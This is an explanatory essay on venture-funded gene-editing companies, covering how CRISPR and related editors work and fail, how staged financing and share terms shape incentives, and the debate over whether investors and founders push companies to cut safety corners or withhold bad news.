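# Venture-funded gene-editing companies: how investors, founders and deadlines affect safety and disclosure

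## How gene-editing companies are funded, run and regulated

Gene editing means changing DNA at a chosen place in the genome. Doctors use it to treat inherited diseases, for instance by switching off a gene whose protein does harm. University laboratories invented most of the tools, but young companies do much of the work of turning them into medicines, and most of those companies depend on venture capital. Venture capital funds buy shares in young private companies, expecting a few large successes to pay for many failures. The work is slow. CRISPR Therapeutics, one of the earliest such companies, started in 2013, and regulators did not approve its first treatment, developed with the larger drug maker Vertex, until the end of 2023. People disagree about whether depending on investors for that long makes a company less careful with patients, or less open when something goes wrong.

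### What the tools do

CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known gene-editing tool, has two parts. Cas9 is a bacterial enzyme that cuts both strands of DNA, and a guide RNA, a short strand that scientists write to match the target, directs it to the right place. The cell then repairs the break. *The hidden risks of CRISPR/Cas* (Aussel, Cathomen and Fuster-García, 2025) explains that the cell usually joins the loose ends and drops or adds a few DNA letters in the process, which is often enough to disable a gene. If scientists also supply a DNA template, some cells copy it into the gap and make an exact change, but human cells do this less often.

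Base editing and prime editing avoid cutting both strands of DNA. A base editor joins a weakened Cas9, which cuts only one strand, to an enzyme that converts one DNA letter into another, such as C into T. A prime editor joins the weakened Cas9 to an enzyme that writes DNA from a template in the guide RNA. According to *Recent Advances in CRISPR/Cas Technologies for Biological Discovery, Therapeutics, and Diagnostics*, prime editing can make all twelve possible single-letter swaps, as well as insertions and deletions.

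The medicines in trials use somatic editing, which changes a living patient's cells in a way that the patient's children do not inherit. Heritable editing changes embryos, eggs or sperm, and those changes can pass to descendants. Congress bars the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from reviewing heritable editing.

### What can go wrong

A guide RNA can steer Cas9 to a stretch of DNA that only resembles the target, causing what biologists call an off-target edit. Most off-target edits are rare and harmless, but one that disables a tumour-suppressing gene could start a cancer. The risk also depends on the patient's genome. CRISPR Therapeutics and Vertex developed exa-cel, sold as Casgevy, to treat sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders. Aussel and colleagues fault the developers for overlooking ancestry. About 8% of people of African ancestry, among whom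 sickle cell disease is more common, carry a variant that creates an extra off-target site, and researchers later found low-level editing there.

Cas9 can also do damage at the correct site. The chromosome may lose thousands or millions of letters, or a whole arm, instead of a few letters. The standard laboratory test can miss this because it copies and reads the stretch of DNA between two marker sites. If a deletion has removed one of the markers, the damaged DNA is neither copied nor counted. A company can therefore report its results honestly and still understate the harm from its edits. Attempts to improve precision have sometimes caused more damage. Aussel and colleagues describe experiments with AZD7648, a compound that blocks the cell's usual repair route so that more cells copy the supplied DNA template. It made large deletions more common and translocations, in which pieces of different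 chromosomes join, a thousand times more frequent.

Large deletions are about 20 times rarer with base and prime editors than with Cas9, according to *Genomic medicine in hepatology*. But base editors make other errors, including "bystander" edits to neighbouring DNA letters. *Beyond Precision* (2026) gives these as a reason to judge an editor by everything it produces, not only by the cuts it avoids.

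Getting the editor into the body creates other hazards. With exa-cel, doctors remove blood stem cells, technicians edit them in a laboratory, and the patient receives them back. Other treatments edit cells inside the body, most often in the liver, because lipid nanoparticles naturally collect there. These tiny fat particles carry the editor's instructions through the blood, and they can inflame the cells lining the liver's blood vessels. *Rethinking CRISPR delivery for liver-targeted gene editing* stresses that a single infusion reaches the whole organ at once, leaving no healthy reserve if the reaction turns severe. *Mechanisms of and mitigating strategies for cellular immune responses to CRISPR-associated nucleases* (2026) reports that in early trials of two such treatments, some patients' liver enzymes rose, a sign of injury, then returned to normal within eight weeks without medical help.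 One suspected cause is an immune attack on cells that contain Cas9, because Cas9 comes from a bacterium that commonly infects people. The other main carrier, a harmless virus, also provokes immune reactions, which limit the chance of giving a second dose.

Above all, doctors can treat the consequences of an edit but cannot withdraw it or lower the dose afterwards. A patient who reacts badly to a pill can stop taking it, and the drug leaves the body. The instructions the nanoparticles carry also break down within days, but the changed DNA lasts as long as the cell lives and passes to the cells that descend from it. For this reason the FDA recommends that companies follow patients for up to 15 years.

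### From the laboratory to the stock market

A typical gene-editing company might start when two professors cure a rare liver disease in mice by editing one gene. Their university owns the patents, so the company they found needs a licence to develop the treatment. In return, the university receives fees, a percentage of any sales and often a small stake in the company. A venture fund then invests a few million dollars, called a seed round, so the company can repeat the experiment and hire staff. Larger rounds follow, called Series A, Series B and so on.

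Gene-editing companies raise money through staged financing, in which each round depends on what the company has achieved since the last. Pollman's *Adventure Capital* (2024), a legal history of venture capital, dates the practice to the 1970s, when investors learned to give a company enough money to reach an agreed milestone and keep the option of abandoning it there. For a gene-editing company, the milestones are typically a result in animals, permission to start a human trial and the first data from patients. Between rounds, the company tracks its runway, the number of months it can operate before its cash runs out. A company with $30 million in the bank and costs of $1.5 million a month has a runway of 20 months. Raising the next round may take six of those months, so the company needs its result within about 14 months.

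The table follows the invented company's ownership.

| Stage | New money | Founders, staff and university | Venture investors | Public shareholders | Who usually controls the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | none | 100% | 0% | 0% | Founders |
| Seed | $6m | 70% | 30% | 0% | Founders, with one investor present |
| Series A | $30m | 42% | 58% | 0% | Neither side alone; an independent director often holds the balance |
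| Series B | $60m | 28% | 72% | 0% | Investors and independent directors |
| Stock-market listing | $200m | 21% | 54% | 25% | Independent directors, with early investors still present |

The later private rounds are ordinary in size. In the first half of 2026, the median round was $29 million for companies still testing in animals, $40 million for those in the first phase of human trials and $63 million for those in the second, according to J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026).

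Founders and staff own common shares. Investors buy preferred shares, which normally carry the same votes but come with a liquidation preference, so if the company is sold or closes, investors get their money back before common shareholders receive anything. Suppose a larger firm buys the invented company after its Series B for $100 million. The investors take back the $96 million they put in, which leaves $4 million for the founders, staff and university, although those three groups own 28% of the shares. They would get nothing if the price were below $96 million. At $600 million, the investors do better by converting their preferred shares into common shares and taking 72%, which leaves $168 million for the others.

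Besides votes and board seats, investors bargain for vetoes over major decisions. A fund with 30% of the shares may be able to block a sale or a new share issue. But a founder whom many investors want to back can sometimes insist on shares with extra votes and keep control through every funding round.

A venture fund raises money from pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions, usually for 10 to 12 years. By the end of that term it has to turn its shares in companies into cash, ideally by selling the companies or listing them on a stock exchange. A drug that needs ten years of work does not fit easily into a fund that has already spent two or three years choosing companies, so gene-editing companies tend to list or sell while their product is still in trials. Pollman calls it a puzzle that funds have kept the same term across industries that mature at such different speeds.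 A few investments bring in most of a successful fund's profit, so the fund looks for companies that could become enormous and accepts that many of the rest will fail.

Outsiders can also learn more about a company once it is listed. A private company answers mainly to its investors, under contracts the public does not see, and US securities law requires little of it beyond limits on who may buy its shares. A listed company must publish regular accounts and describe its risks, and both the government and its shareholders can sue it for misleading investors.

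In either kind of company, directors ordinarily run the business for the benefit of shareholders. Some founders instead form a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In Delaware, where most venture-backed companies register, only shareholders, not patients, can sue the directors for neglecting that purpose.

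### The FDA's gate

Before trying an editor in patients, a gene-editing company tests it in cells and animals, looking for a useful effect, a tolerable dose and signs of harm. The FDA and its European counterpart expect the company to check for off-target edits, damage at the target site and larger rearrangements of the chromosomes. The company then files an investigational new drug application with the FDA, setting out those results, the manufacturing process and the trial plan. The trial may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days and an ethics committee approves the plan.

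Phase 1 tests whether the treatment is safe in a small group, often starting with a low dose and raising it gradually. Phase 2 tests for signs that it works and determines the dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the existing treatment in a larger group, and the company then applies for a licence to sell it. Trials for rare diseases often merge these phases and may enrol only a few dozen people, so they can miss rare injuries. If a treatment seriously injures one patient in a thousand, the chance of at least one case appearing in a trial of 50 people is about 5%.

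Many trials also have an independent safety board, a panel of outside doctors and statisticians who review the results as they accumulate, including which patients received the treatment. The company's own staff usually cannot see this information. The board can recommend a pause, but the company appoints and pays its members, and FDA rules require one only in special cases. The company must also report serious unexpected side effects to the FDA by set deadlines.

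The FDA's strongest tool during a trial is the clinical hold, an order that stops a trial or keeps it from starting. In October 2025 it placed holds on two late-stage trials of NTLA-2001, a CRISPR treatment that Intellia Therapeutics delivers to the liver in lipid nanoparticles, after a patient suffered serious liver injury. Intellia reported the patient's death in early November. The agency lifted one hold in January 2026 and the other in March, with closer monitoring of patients' livers, according to *Two Classes of Protein Therapeutics*. A hold also costs money, since the company must keep paying salaries and rent. A five-month hold would use up a quarter of the invented company's Series A money.

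### How much money there is

Venture funding for drug companies peaked in 2021, fell by half over the next two years and has partly recovered. J.P. Morgan gives these worldwide totals:

| Year | Total | Rounds | Seed and Series A | Series B and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $45.1bn | 803 | $12.7bn | $32.4bn |
| 2022 | $28.1bn | 564 | $8.9bn | $19.2bn |
| 2023 | $22.8bn | 465 | $8.7bn | $14.0bn |
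| 2024 | $26.5bn | 461 | $10.0bn | $16.5bn |
| 2025 | $29.1bn | 505 | $11.1bn | $18.0bn |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3bn | 235 | $4.8bn | $11.5bn |

Other counts differ because they cover different sets of companies. Orrick's *A Quarterly Report on Financing Trends* (2026) counts $14.9 billion in 633 deals across all US life sciences in the first half of 2026. HSBC Innovation Banking's total for all of health care is $60 billion for 2025. S&P Global (2026), with a narrower count of US biotechnology companies, found a fall to 237 rounds worth $13.3 billion, the lowest number and value since at least 2021. The broader totals thus show a recovery, but it has reached relatively few companies.

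Gene editing has benefited little from the rebound in biotech venture funding. The trade publication BioPharma Dive (2026), which tracks companies backed by 26 venture firms, counted $9.1 billion in funding in the first half of 2026. Makers of cell and genetic medicines were on course for only about $2 billion in the full year, about the same as in most years since 2022. An analyst at the research firm Pitchbook gave three likely reasons: disappointing sales of treatments such as Casgevy, worrying side effects in trials and tougher scrutiny from regulators. About two-thirds of all the rounds went to companies that already had a drug in human testing. Wu (2026), in *Young startups miss out on biotech venture funding rebound, MassBio says*, reports that funding is also slowing for young Massachusetts companies with the "riskiest science".

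The Innovative Genomics Institute (2024), a CRISPR research centre in California, described companies responding to scarce funding by laying off staff, dropping early projects and concentrating on getting their most advanced products to market quickly. This could lead companies to take more care over the remaining products or to rush them.

### Three views of the risk

Critics of venture capital expect it to make companies rush. A company that must show a result before its money runs out has reason to choose the faster experiment, interpret an ambiguous liver test favorably or keep bad news within the board. Its investors hold shares in dozens of companies and can absorb the failure of one, but a patient with a damaged liver cannot offset that harm.

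Defenders of the present system reply that few young companies face such close inspection. The FDA reviews the data before the first patient is treated and can stop a trial at any point. Much of the money comes from specialist funds that invest mainly in life sciences and employ scientists to check a company's claims. These investors know that one death can wipe out the value of a company with a single product, so defenders argue that self-interest gives them a reason to be cautious.

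A third camp blames founder control, meaning a founder's power to outvote other shareholders and choose the board, usually through shares with extra votes. In an ordinary company, investors and independent directors can dismiss a chief executive who hides results. When the founder can outvote everyone else, investors can only complain or sell their shares, and taking less venture money would not change that.

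The three views lead to different predictions. If shortage of cash weakens safety, companies near the end of their runway should take more risks with patients, or disclose less, than similar companies with two years of money. If oversight is what keeps companies careful, trouble should cluster where no regulator checks the product before people use it. If founder control is the danger, the worst cases should involve founders whom nobody could remove. The case against venture capital further requires that venture-backed companies do worse than large drug companies, which also run trials against deadlines and have reasons to keep quiet about bad results.

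## The case that venture funding weakens safety

Critics worry about haste. In NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025), Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, said that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things had worked badly in health care, and that in reproduction "the things you are breaking are babies".

Greely was speaking of startups that hope to edit embryos, but others make the same complaint about medicine in general. In *Why Silicon Valley Keeps Getting Biotechnology Wrong*, Johnston (2017) objected that two years after the blood-testing company Theranos collapsed, investors were still putting tens of millions of dollars into health companies with no published research. Johnston argued that when Uber or Airbnb breaks a rule, the result is lost money, but that the same haste in medical science is more dangerous (reprinted in Mike the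 Mad Biologist, 2017).

The Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group in Berkeley, California, objects to the business as well as the haste. Its director, Katie Hasson, fears "market-based eugenics", in which companies sell genetic advantages to parents who can pay. The group also argues that private money puts research beyond the rules that bind universities. *Silicon Valley's race to produce genetically engineered humans*, on the group's blog, Biopolitical Times, quotes the bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn, who helped write a 2020 report on heritable editing for the US and British science academies. Kahn said he and his colleagues had expected the research to stay in universities, "so the rules would apply". Undark (2026) reports a related worry that one determined company might decide for itself when the technology is ready.

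The Center opposes heritable editing regardless of who funds it, so much of its case would also apply to a government programme. Preventive, a San Francisco startup, has raised $30 million to work on embryo editing, according to *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026). In KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, Preventive's researchers agree that someone may take "dangerous shortcuts", but they blame fringe groups and the lack of a clear legal route.

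### Scientists with a stake

Critics also doubt the independence of the experts who advise on the rules. The philosopher Alexander Christian makes this case in *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* (2022). The paper defines a conflict of interest, in the standard way, as a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to distort professional judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. Many leading CRISPR scientists have founded companies, own shares in them or sit on their advisory boards. Some of them also draft calls for a moratorium, judge which groups deserve a hearing and assure the public that a "responsible pathway" to editing exists.

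Christian complains that details of these scientists' commercial ties are sometimes hard to find, and that the scientists usually do not mention them when they argue for a policy in public. Christian also objects that knowing how to edit a genome does not make someone an authority on whether to do it, and that nobody elected these experts to speak for everyone else. Concern about commercial ties is older than CRISPR. Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999 in a gene-therapy trial whose lead scientist had founded a company with an interest in the work.

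Christian himself treats money as only part of the problem. He also describes conflicts of commitment, in which one professional duty interferes with another. An embryo researcher on an ethics committee may favour lenient rules because strict ones would end her experiments, even if she owns no shares. Replacing venture capital with public grants would not remove that conflict.

Christian's main example is He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that two babies had been born from embryos he had edited. He had founded two companies and received about 1 million yuan ($144,000) in start-up money through a Chinese government programme, as well as money from private investors. Christian argues by analogy that similar interests may influence the eminent scientists who now shape policy. The analogy is weak because ambition could explain He's experiment just as well as money. One of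 his companies developed a DNA-sequencing machine, the other screened people for cancer, and Christian concedes that crucial details of He's financial connections remain unclear.

A commercial interest can favour caution. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members develop cell and gene therapies, joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Companies that treat living patients have a lot to lose from a scandal over gene-edited babies. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR and co-founded a company with the head of Preventive, has also urged restraint on embryo editing, Business Standard (2025) reports. By contrast, Biopolitical Times' *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports that two American embryo researchers, Dieter Egli and Shoukhrat Mitalipov, have applied for patents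 on heritable editing. To judge these scientists' advice, the public needs to know whether their commercial interests favour caution or heritable editing, which supports Christian's call for fuller disclosure.

Disclosure would leave the incentives themselves alone, though. The most developed account of those comes from two law professors, Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley.

### Why a venture fund prefers risk

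In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that venture capitalists now use their influence to make companies take more risk than the founders would choose. From the 1990s, economists and legal scholars had described venture capitalists mainly as monitors who took board seats, watched founders closely and replaced those who performed badly. Broughman and Wansley argue that this description no longer fits.

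People who argue that venture funding weakens safety start with how funds make money. In data from one large institution that had invested in many venture funds, about 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns, and the most successful funds had more losing investments than the others. Suppose a fund puts equal amounts into twenty companies. If nineteen fail and the last returns sixty times its stake, the fund has tripled its money. Scott Kupor, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, has said that "you can't de-risk your way to a winning venture fund". The fund's managers typically keep 20% of the profits and share none of the losses, which makes a gamble even more attractive.

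Founders, by contrast, may have most of their wealth and reputation depending on one company, so they have reason to prefer a modest success to a small chance of a huge one. Investors can make caution less attractive to founders through the liquidation preference on their shares. Broughman and Wansley illustrate this with an example in which investors put in $20 million and the founder chooses between a cautious plan and a risky one. Each of four outcomes is equally likely.

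| Outcome | Cautious plan: value of company | Left after investors take $20m | Risky plan: value of company | Left after investors take $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $20m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $25m | $5m | $50m | $30m |
| 4 | $75m | $55m | $150m | $130m |

The risky plan is worth more on average, $50 million against $33 million, but half the time it leaves the company worthless. If the investors held common shares, a risk-averse founder would choose the cautious plan. But when they hold preferred shares, the founder gets nothing from a company worth $12 million or $20 million, so the risky plan pays the founder at least as much in every outcome.

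The example depends on participating preferred shares, whose owners get their investment back and then also share in what remains. Investors have used these less since 2008. Broughman and Wansley accept that the more usual convertible preferred shares could sometimes discourage risk, when a company's likely value is near the point where investors would convert.

Beyond share terms, the paper describes an unwritten bargain in which founders pursue risky plans and investors look after them in return. Investors may let founders sell some shares early, leave them in charge when the company struggles and find them a new job if it fails. There is considerable evidence of such leniency. The share of boards that venture investors controlled after the Series A round fell from 37% in 2002 to 10% in 2017. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founders who served as chief executive had lost the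 job within 40 months. Among companies first funded between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had replaced the founder within four years.

If this account is right, founder control and venture capital are not rival explanations of bad behaviour, because investors give founders control in return for taking risks. However, the figures cover startups of every kind. Founders of gene-editing companies may be less able to keep control, because they must sell several large stakes before they have anything to sell to patients.

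A Delaware lawsuit over Good Technology, which made security software for mobile devices, gives a rare view of investors gambling as a company ran out of cash. In March 2015, with large debts due within a year, the board turned down an $825 million offer because it expected a stock-market listing to value the company at $1 billion or more. Poor results led it to postpone the listing, and BlackBerry bought the company that September for $425 million. The common shareholders received only $40 million in total and sued. In one email from the case, a colleague reassured an investor on the board that "it only takes a few great wins to make a great fund". The judge, Travis Laster, allowed the case to proceed, citing evidence that the directors' own financial interests had made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary". The parties settled for $52 million.

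Broughman and Wansley's argument does not yet concern patients. They define a high-risk strategy as one that makes a company's financial results more variable. A fund can take that kind of risk by backing an untried gene editor for a common disease, without skipping any safety tests. Broughman and Wansley also acknowledge that they infer what investors advise in private from what investors recommend in public. A critic who wants to connect their argument with harm to patients has to show that neglecting safety is profitable.

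### Money released at milestones

The link between venture funding and weaker safety looks strongest in staged financing. A funding round usually gives a company enough money for 12 to 24 months, and one study that Broughman and Wansley cite found a median gap of 14 months between rounds. This arrangement rewards the company that reaches its milestone soonest, although scholars of the monitoring school regard investors' option to walk away between rounds as a safeguard. If the milestone is treating the first patient, watching edited animals for liver damage for another six months uses up money for salaries and rent without bringing the company closer to that milestone.

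Investors can raise the pressure by setting targets. Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance startup Zenefits, recalled telling an investor on his board that the company planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014. The investor told him to aim for five times as many. Zenefits also let people without licences sell insurance, until regulators in Washington state investigated. This conversation shows how a growth target can leave little time for complying with the law, though it does not prove that investors caused the violations.

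Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, has written that founders should "let fires burn" and attend first to whichever problem would kill the business soonest. A gene-editing company with ten months of cash that followed this rule would put its funding ahead of the risk of off-target edits, because running out of money could kill it within the year, while a cancer caused by such an edit might not appear for a decade. Hoffman acknowledges that synthetic biology needs tighter risk management, so it would be unfair to read him as recommending the rule for medicine.

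Broughman and Wansley add that a company's need for cash gives its investors power over it. Once a startup can fund itself, investors can no longer threaten to withhold the next round and have only their contractual rights. Many software companies can reach that point within a few years, but a company developing a gene-editing treatment may go ten years without sales. Its founders therefore depend on investors' approval while they make most of their decisions about safety.

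Investors could just as well use milestone payments to encourage caution, for example by paying the next instalment only after a long animal safety study.

### Harm that the company cannot pay for

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only the money they invested. If a court awards injured patients $200 million and the company has $20 million, the patients go without most of their compensation. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Broughman and Wansley conclude that startups will leave some of the cost of their risks to other people in this way, and that further harms will appear only after the investors have sold their shares. In *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance* (2023), a short summary of the argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they warn that society may have to bear "unbargained-for risks".

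The 15-year follow-up that the FDA recommends for gene-editing treatments can outlast a venture fund, and a fund may hold shares in any one company for only part of the fund's life. If an edited cell gives rise to a tumour in the twelfth year, the early investors will probably have taken their profits already, and the company may have closed.

Limited liability protects the owners of every company, and a small biotech firm living on bank loans would be just as unable to pay compensation as a venture-funded one. Venture capital matters because it lets companies with few assets test powerful treatments on people. A large drug maker has other products and factories that a court can order it to use for compensation, so its shareholders have more to lose from the same lawsuit. The authors doubt that any simple policy change would curb the excesses of risk-seeking investors without losing the benefits.

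### What bad news costs

A worrying result also lowers the price at which a company can sell its next shares. In the invented company described earlier, the founders, staff and university together own 42% after the Series A round. The company then raises $60 million at a price that values the existing business at $120 million, so the new investors get a third of the company and the founders' group keeps 28%. If a few patients' liver tests came back abnormal before the round closed, and investors would pay only half as much per share, the same $60 million would buy half the company and leave the founders' group with 21%. If a larger firm later bought the company for $600 million, the group would receive $42 million less.

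The loss could be greater. Many venture contracts protect earlier investors when a company sells shares at a lower price than before, by letting their preferred shares convert into more common shares. Those extra shares would reduce the founders' stake below 21%.

Founders who plan to sell some of their own shares in the same round have another reason to want a high price. Broughman and Wansley note that founders who privately think their company is overvalued may be the most eager to sell. They still see some benefit in these sales, because a founder who has cash from selling shares depends less on one company and may accept closer supervision.

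Few outsiders can notice what a private company leaves out. The founders and the investors on its board are the most likely to know, but they have little reason to sue each other, and venture capitalists almost never criticise founders in public. Still, knowingly hiding a bad result from someone who is buying shares can be fraud, and most people would hesitate to do it. Not running the test is much easier, because the company then has no result to hide and can truthfully tell investors that it knows of no problem.

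### A worked example

An invented case shows how these incentives combine. A company is deciding whether to run a safety study that regulators have not demanded and that would use up its runway. There is a 10% chance that its treatment has a toxic effect, and the study would catch 80% of such cases. If the treatment is safe and the company raises more money, the shareholders gain $300 million. Otherwise they gain nothing. The chance of new funding is 70% if the company skips the study and 40% if it runs it. Leaving lawsuits aside, the two choices are worth:

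- Skip the study: 0.9 × 0.7 × $300 million = $189 million
- Run the study: 0.9 × 0.4 × $300 million = $108 million

Skipping the study is therefore worth $81 million more to shareholders. It also raises patients' chance of receiving a toxic treatment from 2% to 10%, assuming the company will treat them whether or not it raises new funding. The risk of lawsuits would change the company's choice only if it expected to pay more than about $1 billion ($81 million ÷ 0.08) for the harm. If it treated patients only after raising new money, that figure would be about $1.3 billion.

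A company of this size could not pay such a sum. Suppose the harm came to $500 million and the company had $30 million in cash and insurance when patients sued. Running the study would then spare patients an expected $40 million of harm (0.08 × $500 million) but save the company only $2.4 million in expected compensation (0.08 × $30 million). Each percentage point in the chance of funding is worth $2.7 million to shareholders, so even a one-point advantage for companies that skip the study would outweigh the threat of a lawsuit.

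That is the critics' argument at full strength, and it rests on one assumption, that investors prefer the company that skipped the study. Let them insist on the study instead, so that the chance of funding is 70% with it and 30% without it:

| | Chance of funding with study | Chance of funding without study | Value with study | Value without study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors reward speed | 40% | 70% | $108m | $189m |
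| Investors insist on the study | 70% | 30% | $189m | $81m |

The company now gains $108 million by running the study, even though its treatment is no safer than before and its shareholders care no more about patients. Patients would be much less likely to be harmed, but those who were harmed still could not collect full compensation.

Which row is closer to the truth depends partly on whether investors can tell a company that ran a thorough study from one that did not, and partly on whether they expect to still own shares when a hidden problem comes to light. An investor who hopes to sell at a stock-market listing in eighteen months may care little about a tumour that takes ten years to grow, but a good deal about liver damage that would show within weeks. Broughman and Wansley do not measure such preferences, and their evidence comes mostly from software and consumer startups. They and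 two other colleagues are studying founders' exposure to risk further in *De-Risking the Founder*, which Wansley (2026) lists as empirical work in progress.

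## The case that regulators and expert investors keep companies careful

Defenders of the present system dispute the critics' assumption that investors prefer a company that skips a safety study. They argue that in medicine, whoever pays for a trial wants to know about a toxic effect before paying, and that the FDA will not simply take the company's word. They add that only private investors will pay to take most treatments through trials, and that excessive caution also leads to deaths.

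### What the FDA can stop

A company may begin treating patients in a trial if the FDA does not object within 30 days of receiving its application, but the agency has broad power to object. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal rules, the FDA can put a trial on hold by telephone if patients face an unreasonable risk of injury, if the doctors running the trial are unqualified, or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. The agency is supposed to answer a company's complete reply to a hold within 30 days, but the company must wait for permission even if that deadline passes. The FDA can also move to end a trial programme if the company files an untrue statement or leaves out a material fact.

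The agency uses these powers. Its drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal 2022, the most in 12 years, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. But holds on gene and cell therapies, which a different FDA centre reviews, were falling. Companies may have learned to prepare better applications, or reviewers may have become more lenient. The count alone doesn't show which.

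Under the rule about missing information, a reviewer can refuse to let a trial start until the company fills any gap left by a skipped study. This addresses one of the critics' stronger points, that a company can avoid bad news by not running the test. But it works only if the reviewer knows which test to ask for. For years the standard laboratory test missed large deletions at the cut site, so a reviewer relying on it would have missed them too. A hold also does less for patients in a gene-editing trial than in an ordinary one, because the regulations call for taking current patients off the drug, which does not help someone whose DNA the editor has already changed.

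### What specialist investors check

Specialist investors look at a company's science before the FDA does. Bruce Booth of Atlas Venture, a Massachusetts firm that invests only in biotechnology, argues in LifeSciVC's *Twenty Years In Early Stage Biotech VC (Part 1)* (2025) that many published findings are too weak to build a medicine on. Atlas therefore often starts with a small seed investment to pay for repeating the academic experiment. Booth has shut down a number of young companies because the finding did not hold up.

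Booth is just as strict about trials. He says a startup's chief medical officer should approve every patient who enters an early trial, and staff should be at the hospital for the first doses. He has seen trials enrol patients they should not have, and trial sites invent data to get paid. He tells companies to run the experiments that could expose a false positive "before you put patients at risk".

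Booth also admits that he occasionally hears people say "we don't want to know that answer" because they fear the data would end the drug's development before a trial or a sale. He considers this almost always a mistake, but the temptation the critics describe evidently exists in companies that specialists fund. Repeating the original experiment also mostly shows whether a treatment works, and a gene editor can switch off its target as the professor reported while damaging DNA somewhere else.

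### Who loses when a treatment fails

Young biotech companies tend to have one product, so a serious injury can destroy most of the value of their investors' stake. Odouard, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, studied nine venture-backed companies that took medicines such as antibodies and gene therapies to FDA approval without selling or licensing them. The companies raised a median of $304 million for each approved product, including what they spent on failures. Six of the nine had only one approved product. *Promises Past and Future*, a study of newspaper coverage of gene therapy, found that reporters presented side effects and halted trials as threats to investors' confidence.

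But such a company can also fail for reasons other than safety. Bluebird bio, one of the nine, raised about $1.8 billion and won approval for four cell and gene therapies, but a private equity firm bought it in 2025 for $29 million. A company that knows it may fail even with approved products has reason to hurry as well as to be careful.

New investors have more reason than existing shareholders to insist on the study. A toxic treatment is worth little whether the company discovers the problem in a mouse or in a patient, so finding out early saves only the money not yet spent, and most of that belongs to the next investor. In the critics' example, the shareholders already expected nothing from a toxic treatment, and skipping the study still left them better off. Suppose a fund is about to invest $60 million in that company, and the study has the same 8% chance as before of exposing a toxic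 treatment. The study spares the fund an expected loss of $4.8 million (0.08 × $60 million), so the fund should insist on it if the cost, including the delay, is lower than that.

The best argument for staged financing as a safeguard is that every round brings in a new investor who has not yet committed money. The safeguard depends on that investor knowing which study to ask for, which is why defenders of staged financing emphasize specialists.

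### Who else would pay

Defenders also say that without private money most treatments would never get through trials. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* (Zhou, Jackson and Ledley, 2023) compares trial spending by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, on 387 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2019 with estimates of what companies spend. For each drug whose trials it supported, the NIH spent about a tenth of what a company typically spends on trials. The proportion was about a quarter in phase 1 and less than 5% in phase 3, the most expensive stage. For-profit companies sponsored 99.4% of the products approved in that decade.

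In the same data, companies benefited from public money through NIH grants, which supported basic or applied research behind 386 of the 387 drugs at a cost of $247 billion. The US government mostly does not pay for trials, but the figures do not show that governments could not. Large drug makers also account for much of the industry's spending, so drug development can need private money without needing venture capital.

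### What people in the field believe

The fullest study of how people in gene editing see this arrangement is *The public-private research ecosystem in the genome editing era* (Major, Davis and colleagues, 2024). As part of a longer project on the governance of gene editing, the team interviewed 92 people for about an hour each between April 2021 and March 2023. The interviewees included scientists, company executives and members of organisations that try to influence the rules. Thirty-five were based in the US, 22 in continental Europe, 11 in the UK and the rest elsewhere. Nineteen worked in the private sector or had collaborated with it.

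Interviewees said university scientists routinely hand promising treatments to startups, often their own. One scientist sat on the boards of about 30 companies and had co-founded four.

Few interviewees thought that this arrangement distorted research or endangered patients. A physician-scientist complained that companies want their money back quickly and may recruit patients aggressively, but did not believe that companies influence the results. The same person said that companies worry about liability, so behaving ethically is "in their best interest". A biotech executive said that it would be hard to raise money for a company heading into an ethical controversy, and called the prospect "our nightmare". Others expected companies to avoid rushing research because doing so threatens profits. Liability is a weak deterrent for a startup that could never pay a large judgment, but such a startup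 still has reason to fear losing investors.

Interviewees worried more about who would get the treatments. Casgevy costs $2.2 million per patient in the US, and several scientists expected gene editing to go mainly to the rich. Some also thought that companies neglect rare diseases in favour of common ones.

Many of the scientists complained about regulation. One called the rules "overly onerous" and said they benefit only established companies. Another compared the FDA to Chicken Little, always fearing disaster. A third had dealt with two oversight committees, one of which wanted the lab's monkeys killed every year while the other wanted the same monkeys kept forever.

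Scientists outside the US were more sceptical of the whole system. One European argued that a state could develop treatments without needing to make a profit. Another thought it "completely immoral" that American companies should own treatments built on research that French patients had helped to fund, and charge prices those patients could not afford. An Australian scientist, however, envied the American system.

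The study has weaknesses as evidence that companies are careful. Public-private partnership was not on the interviewers' list of topics. Interviewees kept raising it anyway, which suggests that it matters to people in the field, and nobody led them towards a particular answer. But the interviewers did not ask all 92 people whether profit affects safety, so those who never mentioned the problem may not have been thinking about it. Most of the people who did raise the subject were participants in the system, and many profit from it. Major and colleagues point this out, note that earlier research treats conflicts of interest as a pervasive problem, and leave open whether the confidence they heard is justified. They did not check it against trial records. The interviews also ended more than two years before the death in Intellia's trial.

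### The cost of delay

One interviewee wanted regulators to weigh safety against "the cost of not doing something". Patients with a fatal disease may die while a company completes studies that turn out to be unnecessary.

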